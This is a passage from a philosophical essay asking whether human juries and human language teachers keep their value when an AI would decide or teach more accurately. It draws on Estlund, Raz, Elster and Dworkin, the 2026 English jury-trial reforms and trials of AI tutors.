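Someone who thinks citizens should keep this power has to explain why they should keep it even if a machine would use it better. Winter (2022) argues in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that AI only has to be better than human judges, not perfect, to play an important role in the courts, and that people may even have an obligation to adopt it when it is better.

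In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government ought to do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. His reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a nutritionist may know exactly what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to take food out of your shopping trolley.

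The same reply applies to an accurate machine. If an engineer brought one into a courtroom and it correctly found the defendant guilty, the guards would still have no right to take the defendant to prison, because the machine would have no authority to decide the case.

Knowledge can make someone a sensible choice for a job, but it doesn't give them the authority to do it. This answers the objection that people do give authority to those who know more. Patients let a surgeon operate because she has studied surgery, but she still needs their consent, however good she is. Governments appoint judges who know the law, but a law professor cannot overrule a judge, even if the professor knows more law.

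This answer defends Estlund's point but makes it a weaker argument for juries. If a judge's authority comes from her lawful appointment and not from her learning, Parliament could pass an Act giving the same authority to a machine on the grounds that it is accurate. Unlike the engineer with the trolley, a court that used the machine under the Act would not be a usurper.

Estlund does ask for more than a lawful appointment. He thinks political power must be justifiable from every reasonable point of view, and that any group proposed as wise rulers will fail this requirement. If the highly educated had extra votes, for example, someone could reasonably suspect them of undetected biases, even if they had none. A citizen might suspect a machine in the same way, but this suspicion of error would be hard to maintain if everyone knew the machine was more accurate than any jury. Estlund also cares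 about accuracy. He does not think a fair coin could settle political questions, and he compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts, which deserve respect partly because trials are designed to find the truth. His view is therefore hard to use in defence of keeping juries when something far more accurate is available.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more direct argument for the machine. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he holds that an authority is normally legitimate over people if following it would help them act better on the reasons that apply to them than deciding for themselves would. A citizen who wants the guilty convicted and the innocent released would do better by following the machine. But Raz excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a husband is plausibly one of these, so a woman may refuse a perfect matchmaker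 even if she ends up with a worse husband.

To use this exception, a defender of juries has to say that guilt is a matter for the community to decide for itself, even if it makes some mistakes. The difficulty is that a wrongful conviction harms the defendant rather than the jurors, whereas a woman who marries the wrong man has to live with her own mistake. Self-government is a good reason to let people make mistakes in their own lives, but a much weaker reason to let jurors make mistakes about a defendant.

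Winter is more worried that an advanced judicial AI could threaten the independence of the courts and help authoritarian governments, since whoever controlled the AI would control every verdict. Twelve people picked at random are harder for a government to control. This is an important reason to keep juries, but it is instrumental, and it would weaken if a legislature found another way to protect the AI from interference.

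### Trying to get it right

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster turned Tocqueville's remark about jurors and litigants into an argument that improving jurors cannot be the main purpose of a jury. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses states that are essentially by-products, which people can reach only while aiming at something else. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, keeps people awake. Elster thinks the benefits of jury service are of this kind. A juror grows more responsible because she is trying to work out whether a man should go to prison. If she served for the sake of her own growth, she would be treating his trial as an exercise and probably wouldn't grow much.

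One answer is that the people who set up an institution can have a purpose that its participants do not share. A headteacher may introduce football to teach children to cooperate, and the children may learn to cooperate even if they care only about winning. A legislature could likewise keep juries for civic education while jurors concentrate on the verdict.

But a court, unlike a headteacher, must disclose its reasons. It orders jurors to leave work and puts a defendant at risk of wrongful conviction, so it owes them all an honest explanation. If the explanation is that a machine would judge better but serving is good for jurors, the defendant learns that her trial is partly a means of educating them. She could fairly ask why her trial has to be used for that.

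Elster's objection concerns states of mind that disappear when someone aims at them, so it does not apply directly to the claim about sharing power. A juror has a vote on the verdict whatever she hopes to get from the experience. Even so, a share in deciding verdicts matters only because verdicts matter, and jurors who wanted the power but did not care whether they convicted the right person would be dangerous.

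Suppose a juror cares about reaching the right verdict, and everyone knows the machine has the better answer. The more seriously she takes her task, the more she will want to know that answer. If the court forbids her to ask, she spends two days on a question the machine has already answered. If the court lets her ask, she will usually agree with the machine, and when she doesn't, she has to believe she noticed something it missed. On Elster's account, her sincere effort teaches her responsibility, but it also gives her a reason to let the machine decide.

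People keep doing things that machines do better. Millions still play chess, for example, although computers have played it better than the world champion since the 1990s. Chakravarti suggests keeping AI out of certain parts of our lives, including the jury room, so that we get used to the unease of choosing without being told what to do. This argument is persuasive for low-stakes activities such as playing chess or writing a wedding speech, but less so when the choice is whether another person goes to prison.

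Chakravarti also writes that "collective governance is something only humans can achieve". But citizens who could vote to switch off a machine court would still be governing in one sense, so she has to explain what deciding cases as jurors adds to that power.

A jury could perhaps take advice from a machine and still decide the verdict, as the jurors Tocqueville described did with advice from a judge. They relied heavily on the judge to guide them through the law, and Tocqueville thought that juries made American judges more powerful. His contemporary Francis Lieber, a German-American political thinker, considered jurors more competent and much less deferential than Tocqueville did. But even the jurors Tocqueville described held real power, because the judge could not convict anyone without them.

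On a factual question, such as who was at the window, having the final say would mostly give jurors the power to make mistakes. It would be worth more on whether a blow was reasonable or whether to condemn a woman for what she did, since citizens have some claim to make those decisions, as they do to choose a government. But much of jurors' day-to-day work is deciding which witness to believe.

### Unwilling sovereigns

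Tocqueville compared the jury to a free public school, but attendance is compulsory. In England, someone who ignores a jury summons can be fined up to £1,000, and many people who receive one ask the court to excuse them or defer their service. If jury service is a share in sovereignty, it seems odd that so many people try to avoid it.

Some of this reluctance is practical. A self-employed plumber loses money every day he sits in court, and a single mother has to find somebody to collect her children. People can also dread a duty and be glad afterwards that they did it. In a Home Office study of jurors at six English courts, published in 2004, most said they would be willing to serve again. Similarly, many Australians grumble about compulsory voting but would still be outraged if the government took away their vote.

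Compulsory service is a bigger problem for the argument than people's reluctance to serve. A state can justify taking two weeks of someone's life when it needs a job done and has no better way to do it. If a machine would reach more correct verdicts, the state would be forcing people to do a job worse than the machine would, to give them a status many haven't asked for. Making service voluntary would fill juries largely with people who like judging others. A lottery that let anyone decline would be a reasonable compromise, but people who lose income by serving, such as self-employed plumbers, would probably decline every time, leaving the share in power to those who could afford it.

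### Restricting jury trial in England and Wales

People in England and Wales have argued since 2025 about whether to hold fewer jury trials. The dispute is a useful test because the government proposed to replace some juries with human judges, not machines. A judge can listen to a defendant, give reasons and be prosecuted for breaking the law, so anyone who objected had to point to something else that a judge sitting alone could not provide.

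The argument began with a review of the criminal courts by the retired judge Brian Leveson. According to JUSTICE, a law reform charity, Leveson recommended that a judge and two magistrates try cases likely to lead to a sentence of three years or less, and that a judge alone try some serious and complex cases, such as complex fraud. Magistrates in England are mostly unpaid volunteers without legal training, so his panel would have kept some ordinary citizens on the bench. The government's plan left out the magistrates, and according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), a judge alone would hear these shorter-sentence cases in a new "Bench Division". They would be "either-way" cases, such as theft, which either magistrates or the Crown Court can try. Defendants in either-way cases would also lose their right to choose the Crown Court, where juries sit.

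The House of Commons gave the bill its second reading in March 2026 by 304 votes to 203, according to New Law Journal's *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials* (2026). The 3,236 people who signed a letter to the prime minister opposing the bill included 22 retired judges and more than 300 KCs (senior barristers). In October the government gave way and scrapped its plan for judge-alone trials, except in technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). It kept its plans to end the defendant's right to choose and to let magistrates impose longer sentences. The bill passed its third reading in the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). As of early December 2026 it is not yet law.

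The government's case was mostly about delay. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court by October, almost a third of them for a year or more. In *Court reform and the future of jury trials*, the crossbench peer Lord Anderson (2026) put the backlog at about twice its pre-pandemic level. Opening the second reading debate, the justice secretary, David Lammy, spoke of "the silence of waiting" endured by victims whose trials had been adjourned three or four times (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 contributions to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2024-26*). Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, told the committee of MPs examining the bill that the time saved would be "enormous" (Hansard, 2026).

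Many of the replies were also about delay. The House of Commons Justice Committee said the government should have produced firmer evidence that judge-only trials save time, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*. It also doubted that magistrates could take on the extra work. There were about 15,000 magistrates in 2025, and the committee called the target of 21,000 by 2029 unrealistic. An amendment recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 5* would have delayed judge-alone trials until the government had evidence of how long defendants might wait for written judgments after conviction.

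Accuracy had a smaller part in the dispute. Delay can cause mistakes because witnesses forget things, but ministers mainly promised faster trials, not more accurate verdicts. The bill's measures against error keep the jurors and tighten the rules on certain types of evidence, to reduce the risk that myths and misconceptions will influence a trial. The Jury Alliance, a campaign against the plans, argued that juries protect people from biased judges and unfair prosecutions.

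The remaining arguments were about who should hold power. In Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), an opponent of the bill objected that defendants would lose the right to be judged by their peers. In its *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), the Green MP Siân Berry defended the jury's freedom to acquit against the law, which she called jury equity. Opposition speakers in an earlier debate called jury trial a fundamental part of the constitution, according to Solicitor News' *MPs reject bid to block jury trial changes* (2026). The Jury Alliance says that juries stop power from being centralised and that no jury will convict anyone under an unjust law. The second claim is wrong, because an English jury convicted Oscar Wilde in 1895 under a law against homosexual acts, and other juries went on convicting men of such acts for decades.

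None of these arguments concerns what jurors would lose. They treat the jury either as something owed to the defendant or as a safeguard against the state, and the second view is instrumental. The government did mention jurors' interests, but it said that judge-alone fraud trials would serve them by sparing jurors the personal and financial burdens of cases that last for months.

An accurate machine could decide all 81,000 cases in an afternoon, which would remove the objection that judge-alone trials save little time, as well as the objection about biased judges. The argument that citizens should hold the power to convict would remain. The government's retreat doesn't show how many people accept that argument, because ministers said they had listened to the strength of feeling and to the committee's evidence, much of which was about courtrooms, staff and time.

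The part of the bill that survived also affects who shares in public power. If magistrates can impose longer sentences, they will keep more cases that would otherwise have gone to the Crown Court. The people deciding those cases will still mostly be ordinary citizens, but they will be volunteers who applied for the role and may hold it for years, rather than people chosen at random. Someone who only wants citizens to take part in judging has little reason to object to this, but someone who thinks every citizen should have an equal chance of sharing in that power does, and would have the same objection if the jury's cases went to a machine.

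## What a language learner gets from a human teacher apart from proficiency

A wrongful conviction harms the defendant, but slow teaching mostly harms the learner who chose the teacher. Suppose an adult chooses an evening class in English, although a machine tutor at home would bring her to the same level in half the time. She may still have good reason to prefer the class if her teacher gives her something besides proficiency. Proficiency here means the skill in using English that examinations try to measure.

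### What trials of AI tutors have found

The largest claims for AI in language learning come from a trial in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). A lottery among students who had volunteered for extra English decided who could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in June and July 2024. The students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompt and walked round the room to keep everyone on task, but did not teach directly. Afterwards, students offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not, enough to lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the ordinary school exam, although it covered the whole year's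 work.

The researchers equate the programme's gains with one and a half to two years of normal schooling, a figure that is high partly because students there usually learn little in a year. Students who lost the lottery had no sessions, so the trial can't show whether eighteen hours with a human tutor would have done more than the chatbot and supervising teacher did.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors directly with human tutors, though in preparation for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, rather than in language learning. It gave 2,383 students practice tests. Between two tests, each student spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors in a text chat, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Human tutors did better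 than the AI tutors by 0.6 points, with a margin of error from 2.2 points in the humans' favour to 1 point in the AI tutors' favour. One AI tutor matched the humans and cost less than seven cents a session, while the going rate for a human tutor is $75 an hour.

The study counted any gap smaller than about 4 points as equivalence, which is generous when tutoring raised scores by only 6 points, though the result was much tighter than that margin. It established equivalence for mathematics and for the two sections combined, but not for the verbal section alone, where human tutors had the highest average gain. The verbal section tests reading and vocabulary, not conversation in a new language.

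Other results are weaker. A two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, reported in *One Click Away*, found that Khan Academy's AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, an effect similar to that of Khan Academy's ordinary exercises. Many children don't use such programs. In two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools, reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the pupils left to work alone never opened it, even though the schools had set aside time for it. Adding a person to keep pupils engaged increased use by one to four minutes a week. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) found that students mastered 36% to 42% more skills after human tutors joined an AI program, but it compared the same students before and after, so it cannot rule out other causes.

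The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* describes a Chinese study in which exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations after five months of broad AI use, a drop more than four times the size of the Nigerian gain. The World Bank warns that something else may have both pushed students towards AI and lowered their marks. The study also looked at AI use in general, which can include getting a chatbot to do homework rather than being taught by it.

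None of these trials compares a machine with a good human teacher of a second language, so the assumption that a machine teaches faster goes beyond the evidence. It is still reasonable, because the Nigerian students used a model that is now several generations old, and ordinary chatbots with little special preparation came close to expert tutors within an hour. The assumption is weakest on motivation. If learners give up on the machine unless a person encourages them, that is a reason to employ the person, but it is an instrumental reason, and it would disappear if the machine could keep them going, as the rest of this argument assumes it can.

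### An exchange among language teachers

In 2024 the *Modern Language Journal* published a column by the applied linguist Richard Kern on where technology was taking language education, along with replies. Kern raised the possibility that programs like ChatGPT had "all but rendered obsolete" personal instruction in languages other than English.

In *Has artificial intelligence rendered language teaching obsolete?*, Handley (2024) listed what a good language teacher can do and checked how much of it software could do. The list includes knowing which points of a language learners find hard, getting them to talk in ways that help them learn, and calming those who are afraid to speak. Handley found Duolingo repetitive and short on explanation. A 2023 comparison found that ChatGPT's comments on the content of students' essays were less informative than teachers' comments, and that it corrected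 grammar so often that teachers thought the corrections demotivating. Handley concluded that AI tutors could at best complement an expert human tutor.

That was a fair verdict on the tools of the time. But a later program could do better on every item in the list, and for a learner whose program already does, Handley's method would give the opposite answer. Han (2026), in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era*, tries to avoid this problem by arguing that nobody can split teaching into separate tasks and hand some of them over. What a teacher notices while marking an essay affects how he explains the next point and what he plans for the following week. This is true, but it explains why teaching is hard to do well, and a machine that did the whole job could connect its parts too. As Yao (2026) points out in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, a case for learning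 that rests on the failures of AI weakens as AI improves.

In a reply to Kern, Xuesong Gao grants that machines can handle transactional language, the kind people use to get something done. As a journal editor, Gao might use Google Translate to read a Turkish colleague's web page and decide whether to ask for a review, and some errors in the translation wouldn't matter. The tools can also handle letters of complaint. But Gao argues that they cannot satisfy deeper needs, such as the wish to belong or to become a certain sort of person. For Gao, the value of language study lies in a journey through life that teachers and learners make together.

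Gao also compares language learners with airline pilots. An autopilot can fly a plane from take-off to landing, but airlines keep pilots in case the technology fails. This reason is instrumental and depends on the machine failing. It is also a reason to know languages rather than to learn them from a human, since a learner taught by a machine would be just as useful in an emergency. Gao adds that people want to remain masters of their tools. They may want this for its own sake, but they could be masters of a translation program without a human teacher.

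People value belonging and identity for their own sake. A man who wants to be a Japanese speaker doesn't want it only for business trips. But these are reasons to learn Japanese instead of relying on a translator, and a machine that taught him faster would make him a Japanese speaker sooner. Only one of Gao's reasons, the shared journey, involves the teacher. Gao admits that the public will need a more persuasive message, and the idea does need more detail, because "journey" could describe almost anything that happens in a classroom.

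### Someone to tell

Beals (2024), in *Grounding AI*, compares chatting with an AI to "talking to a sock-puppet", because the AI has no experiences or history of its own. Beals, who works in language education at the University of Michigan, accepts that a translation program is fine for ordering a hamburger but doubts that people learn whole languages for that. Some of Beals's other complaints are out of date, such as that a chatbot forgets what someone told it a few minutes earlier, but better memory doesn't answer the sock-puppet objection.

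In *Bullshit universities*, the philosophers Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make the stronger claim that AI output is, strictly speaking, meaningless. They borrow an example from Robert Brandom, in which a small child announces that the house is on fire and then sits down to play with a teddy bear. We would say she doesn't know what "fire" means, because someone who means those words is disposed to run. Sparrow and Flenady argue that because a machine is not a moral agent, it can't act on its words, so its words never mean anything.

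This argument seems hasty, because AI programs now book tickets and send messages. A program that reports a fire might also call the fire brigade. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that these aren't really actions, because nobody can hold the program responsible for them. But most people would think the report meant something if a fire engine came as a result.

A learner can want a human listener without taking a side in that dispute. Suppose the student from Madrid says in class, "My sister has had a baby on Sunday." A machine could congratulate her warmly and might ask a better follow-up question than any the teacher would think of. But when she tells the teacher, someone learns that she has become an aunt, and he may be glad. If she told only the machine, she would have practised giving the news, but perhaps no one would have heard it. The value of being heard by someone does not depend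 on the machine making mistakes, and no amount of extra practice would replace it.

The teacher can easily spoil it by replying, "*Had* a baby on Sunday," and turning to the next student. Much classroom talk is like this. Language-teaching researchers use the term "display questions" for questions to which the teacher already knows the answer, such as "What colour is this pen?" Neither the teacher nor the learner is interested in the answer. A learner who spends her evenings answering display questions has a human teacher but gets little of what Beals thinks a chatbot lacks.

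### Someone to read the essay

An essay in Longreads (2025) quotes a college teacher who warns students that nobody will ever again have to read their writing, and urges them to use the chance to give their real opinions.

A teacher may mark an essay for two different purposes. One is to certify how well the student writes English, for an employer who has never met her. Accuracy matters most for this purpose, and a student who fails because the examiner was tired has a serious complaint. A machine should probably do this job if it does it better. Yao thinks that examiners should change what they look for, because a polished essay no longer shows that the student understands it, and suggests asking students to defend their work aloud. But Yao says this is not "a defense of human involvement for its own sake", and a machine could also question students about their work.

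The teacher may also be responding to what the student has written. Sparrow and Flenady write that if AI marked all essays and exams, "no-one takes students, and what they think, seriously", and ask why students should then take their own work seriously. That question is about motivation, so it adds another instrumental reason. Their deeper point draws on Hegel's idea of recognition, according to which people come to see themselves as entitled to be heard because others treat their opinions as deserving an answer.

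Suppose a student writes an essay arguing that Madrid should ban private cars. A machine corrects fourteen errors and accurately places her at upper-intermediate level. Her teacher misses three of the errors but writes in the margin, "What about people who work nights?" His question treats her as someone with a view about cars, which she may or may not be able to defend. If she writes a funny story, she wants to know, among other things, whether it makes him laugh. A machine might correctly predict whether he would, but the story can't make him laugh unless he reads it.

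Human marking often falls short of this too. Sparrow and Flenady complain that university teachers seldom tell students that a claim is wrong, and give good grades for stringing together other people's claims. They admit to some "utopianism" about what universities offered before AI. The good they describe requires a human reader, but a machine could correct the errors and leave the teacher time to argue with students about what they have written.

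### Finding something out together

Alpha School in Austin, Texas, has no teachers in the usual sense. Its pupils spend two hours a day on core subjects with AI software, and the school reports excellent test results. The philosopher Adam Zweber discusses the school in *AI Can't Replace Teachers (Entirely)* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He grants for the sake of argument that AI teaches better than people do, as measured by any ordinary written test. But he objects that pupils who learn only from AI never inquire into anything together, and so miss an activity "valuable both instrumentally and intrinsically".

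The argument Zweber cares about most is that teachers are role models. A teenager who watched the young Rolling Stones might want to start a band, and Zweber doubts that an equally good performance by a machine would have that effect. People take up running after watching the Olympics, he remarks, "not documentaries about cheetahs". Sparrow and Flenady similarly think a teacher shows students what it is like to care about a subject. In a companion paper, *Cut the bullshit*, they add that students who lose contact with human teachers will struggle to develop the skill and motivation to judge what AI tells them. All this may be true, but it makes the teacher's value depend on his effect on students, who would not need him if films of great linguists inspired them just as much.

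Zweber does not say why inquiring together is good in itself, but the value is easy to recognise. Suppose a student asks why English speakers travel *in* a car but *on* a bus. Someone suggests that it depends on size, until someone else points out that people ride *on* bicycles, which are smaller than cars. The teacher proposes that people are *on* anything they can walk about in, but that doesn't explain bicycles either. After ten minutes the class has a rule with two exceptions. The machine would have given them a better rule in five seconds, but then six people would not have spent ten minutes thinking about the same question and changing their minds because of one another. Each person's contribution is part of something they do together, like the cellist's part in the quartet.

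A language teacher and students can grow close by working out a question together, but only if they want the answer. If they kept the discussion going just to feel close, they would no longer be inquiring. Even when a machine could give them the answer, they may want to find it themselves, just as people do crosswords without turning to the solution at the back. This does no harm in a class that gets its prepositions slightly wrong for one evening, but a jury that treated its evidence like a crossword would be doing something terrible to the defendant.

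Students could inquire together without a teacher, which weakens the case for having one. A teacher who knows the rule but hides it to keep them talking isn't even inquiring with them. Zweber's objection is a good reason to learn in a group, but a pupil at Alpha School might get most of the benefit by talking to another pupil.

### Bread with bread

In The Rumpus' *Human Error Is the Point* (2025), Sean Cho, a college teacher, counts a teacher's mistakes as part of what the teacher gives. Most defenders of human judges and teachers instead deny that people make more mistakes or argue that the mistakes are worth accepting. Cho imagines mishearing "Homeric" as "homely" and starting a week of discussion about what makes a hero. Cho also recalls writing "What do you mean?" beside a student's odd sentence. She came to explain that it was her grandmother's saying, which she had translated the way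 she thought it should sound in English.

Suppose the student from Madrid is describing a restaurant that served her rice with potatoes, and she says, "Bread with bread, food for fools." The teacher thinks this is a mistake and corrects it to "bread with butter". The student corrects the teacher in front of the class, explaining in English that "bread with bread" is what her grandmother says when somebody puts two of the same thing together. The class looks for an English equivalent and can't find one.

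At the end of the same lesson, she asks whether "by Friday" and "until Friday" mean the same thing. The teacher, who is looking for his keys, says, "More or less." The next day she writes to her landlord that she will be out of the flat until Friday. She means that she will have moved out by then, but the landlord expects her back at the weekend.

The mistake about the proverb was harmless because it was about what she meant, which she knew better than the teacher did, and because it came to light at once. She had no way to spot the mistake about "until". She had asked because she didn't know, and she believed him because it was his job to know. The teacher's being human doesn't make that answer any better.

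Even the teacher's mistake about the proverb contributed less than Cho suggests. If the teacher had asked the learner what she meant, as Cho did in the margin, she would have given the same explanation. But his error also let her correct him, and he accepted the correction. A relationship in which correction goes both ways has some value because it gives her authority over what she means. A machine that never misunderstood her would give her nothing to correct, and a pretended misunderstanding would be deceptive.

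The value here lies in the teacher's willingness to accept correction. A teacher who made half as many mistakes could be just as willing, so making more mistakes doesn't make a teacher more valuable. Cho's list of human failings also includes forgetting to grade the first assignment until the fourth week of the semester, and the students waiting for their grades may have found that failing harder to appreciate.

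### Joining the people who speak it

The usage of millions of people determines what is correct in English, so no teacher can make someone an English speaker by declaring her one. A learner joins the speech community when its members start treating her as someone to talk to. Learners of French notice this when a waiter in Lyon stops answering them in English. A student with a machine tutor would reach that point sooner.

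A teacher may be the first English speaker to treat a learner as a fellow speaker. When she knows only two hundred words, most strangers will give up on her or switch to her native Spanish, but her teacher talks to her in English anyway. He need not be a native speaker to do this. Most people who speak English today learned it as a second language, and a Korean who teaches it in Seoul is as much a part of the community of English speakers as anyone in Leeds.

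Who the teacher is matters more when a language has few speakers left. English has so many that a learner would usually have little reason to care which of them taught her. Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974, and enthusiasts visited him in his later years to learn from him. A machine trained on old recordings might one day teach Manx that sounds just like his, but his visitors learned the language from a man who had grown up speaking it. That has a relational value, like that of Lincoln's pen, that better recordings could not reproduce.

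### Learners who would choose the machine

People aren't obliged to pursue everything that is good in itself. A nurse from Manila who has a job waiting in Hamburg needs a certificate in German. If a machine tutor helps her earn it six months sooner than a human teacher would, she gains half a year's wages. It would be absurd to tell her that she ought to want a teacher she can talk to about her weekend, and she will meet plenty of German speakers at the hospital.

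The nurse can make this choice for herself, but children don't choose how they learn languages, and one person's choice can affect which options others have. Handley notes that more than ten British university language departments have closed over the past twenty years. If most learners go to machines, someone who would pay for a human teacher despite slower progress may find no class to join.

Other learners speak more freely to a machine. Handley, who is not enthusiastic about replacing teachers, suggests that automated tutors may suit anxious speakers because they are "untiring and nonjudgemental". The education blogger Stephen Downes describes a study of 240 Vietnamese learners of English whose speaking improved more than expected when they practised with AI tools. Fear of losing face had been one of the obstacles for such learners.

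This objection and the value of a human listener have the same source. The student is embarrassed in front of her teacher because he really hears what she says and may think less of her for it. If no one could think anything of her, she would have nothing to fear, but she would also have nobody to tell about her sister's baby. A shy learner can reasonably rehearse with the machine first. Cho describes a student who had not spoken aloud in a classroom since before the pandemic, and how everyone leaned in when the student finally spoke. A year of practice with a machine might have made speaking easier, but the student would still have needed a class that listened.

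Many people have no teacher for a machine to replace. De Simone and colleagues report that about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a text suitable for their age, and that sub-Saharan Africa is badly short of teachers. Sparrow and Flenady call it an open and difficult question whether to offer disadvantaged people an inferior education when the alternative is none, and suggest free textbooks, local investment and correspondence courses instead. Local investment could pay for teachers. But a girl alone with a free textbook has nobody to talk to either, and if a machine teaches her as well as a teacher would, her education is inferior only in lacking what a human teacher offers beyond proficiency, which she would have missed anyway.

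In Benin City the teachers stayed in the room. The stronger worry is that a government with a cheap and effective AI tutor for poor children may later stop trying to find them teachers, while rich parents keep paying for both.

### Teaching or just company

A learner might have a perfect machine tutor and also an English-speaking husband, two close friends at work and a place in a choir. Her friends want to hear about the baby. Her husband laughs at her stories and argues with her about cars, and on long drives they all try to work out why people say "on a bus". These people already give her conversation, readers, fellow inquirers and a place among English speakers. If she has lost nothing by never having a human teacher, then what a human teacher offers apart from proficiency is human company, and a lonely student who values her evening class could get the same from a choir.

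Teaching has value in itself only if it is good that a person helped a student learn, apart from any value in their conversation. That could be true only if the teacher made her progress his own concern. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* describes education as a social relationship in which people work on shared goals and hold themselves accountable to one another. Friends don't usually take responsibility for a student's progress in this way. Most let mistakes pass, and one who corrected every third sentence would soon be tiresome. The student has asked her teacher to interrupt her, and she has a right to complain if he lets her go on saying "until Friday" when she means "by Friday".

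His help must also affect what she learns. If the machine did all the teaching while he sat beside her and took an interest, he would be keeping her company but wouldn't be her teacher. So for her to get this good, he has to do some work that the machine would have done faster, and she has to accept the delay.

Finally, she must have reason to care how she learned English, as well as how good her English is. A woman whose father taught her to swim may be glad that it was him, even if lessons at the pool would have taken half as long. But he was already her father, whereas an evening-class teacher starts as a stranger she pays. A teacher who starts as a stranger can come to matter too, though many don't. Gao still quotes an English teacher's remark from many years ago that people who speak several languages can live several lives.

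Suppose the machine corrected the learner through an earpiece while she chatted with her friends. She would get all the correction and conversation a good teacher could give her, but nobody would be trying to help her learn. Unless she minds that, she has no reason to choose a slower human teacher. If she does mind, an hour a week with one may be worth the delay, and she can still learn irregular verbs from the machine.

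## What should give way when the human judge is less accurate

If a court keeps its juries when a machine is more accurate, the consequences fall on other people, some of whom spend years in prison, and not on the one who made the choice, as they do when a learner chooses a slower human teacher.

Nobody knows how often real juries convict innocent people, so these figures are invented. Suppose 10,000 people stand trial in a year, 1,000 of them are innocent, and juries convict 50 of those 1,000 where a machine would convict 10. Keeping juries then adds 40 wrongful convictions. If each of those 40 people serves five years, they spend a total of 200 years in prison.

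The innocent also get the least in return from human judgement. An innocent woman needs no mercy, and if a machine acquits her, it hardly matters to her that no fellow citizen was there to condemn her. She might have liked twelve neighbours to clear her name in public, but mostly the guilty benefit from a judge who understands what a sentence will do to them, and the share in public power goes to the jurors.

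The 10,000 trials need 120,000 jurors, so there is one extra wrongful conviction for every 3,000 people who serve. The service of 3,000 jurors hardly seems worth five years of an innocent person's life.

### Smaller gaps and smaller stakes

Suppose that juries convict 11 of the 1,000 innocent defendants, one more than the machine. That one person has as strong a complaint as any of the forty. But states already accept risks of this size for much less important reasons. A second forensic expert in every trial would probably prevent some wrongful convictions, and few states pay for one. A country that kept its juries and accepted one extra wrongful conviction in every 10,000 trials would be no more careless with innocent people than states usually are.

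With parking fines, the accuracy gap is the same but the stakes are lower. Suppose that of 1,000 drivers who parked legally, officials would fine 50 and a machine would fine 10. At £70 each, the officials' 40 extra mistakes would cost drivers £2,800, which the council could refund with an apology. That small harm isn't enough reason to have people decide, because a parking fine barely condemns anyone and so a human decision adds little. The council can use whichever method is cheaper, as long as drivers can take a dispute to a person.

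English courts already have an arrangement like this for small debts. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes how a defendant in the online money claims service may admit a debt but ask for time to pay. An algorithm then sets the instalments, and anyone unhappy with them can ask a judge to reconsider.

Whether a less accurate teacher should still mark language essays depends on what the mark is for. Suppose a teacher gives the wrong mark to 50 essays in 1,000 and a machine to 10. If the essays decide who gets into a university, the machine should mark them, because a candidate can lose her place over a wrong mark. If they are homework for an evening class, the teacher should go on marking them, because a wrong mark does the student almost no harm and she can query it the following week.

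A murder trial is harder than any of these cases because mistakes are terrible and there is also a lot to lose by removing the people.

### Ranking, limiting and trading

The simplest rule is to always use the more accurate judge. Under this rule, we would replace the juries when they convict forty more innocent people, but also when the gap is one in a million. Courts do not follow this rule now. In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses a woman whom an informer had falsely accused of cruelty to her children. She sued the child protection charity that had received the tip and asked for the informer's name. The House of Lords let the charity keep it secret, because fewer people would report abuse if they feared exposure. Dworkin adds that if a state put the accuracy of trials above all ordinary public benefits, it could never spend money on a better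 road while it could still make trials more accurate.

A second rule forbids any court to convict without human judgement, however many mistakes this causes. Meliniotis defends a similar rule for construction disputes, arguing that the state should enforce a decision only if a responsible human being can answer for it and the courts can supervise the process. A machine would fail the first condition even if it were cleverer and more accurate than any human tribunal.

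That is easier to accept when two building firms are arguing about a bill than when someone may go to prison. If juries convicted 500 of the 1,000 innocent defendants and the machine convicted 10, it would be unreasonable to keep the juries. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson allow that accuracy can outweigh role-reversibility, so they are not defending a limit. But a limit seems much easier to defend if it forbids a machine to convict anyone by itself but allows it to acquit.

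The third possibility is to weigh accuracy against participation. Someone who would accept one extra wrongful conviction to keep juries, but not forty, does not have to name the exact number where she would change her mind. Similarly, parents let a child cycle to school but not on a motorway, and few could say exactly how much traffic is too much. The danger is that people who can give accuracy and participation any weight they like can justify any conclusion.

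### Moral harm

Dworkin's essay "Principle, Policy, Procedure" suggests a principled way to weigh accuracy against other values. Dworkin begins by supposing that a jury of twenty-five makes slightly fewer mistakes than a jury of twelve but costs far more. He denies that a state wrongs everyone it tries by keeping juries at twelve. Nobody has a right to the most accurate trial possible, and people accept some risk of injustice whenever they sign a contract or trust a friend.

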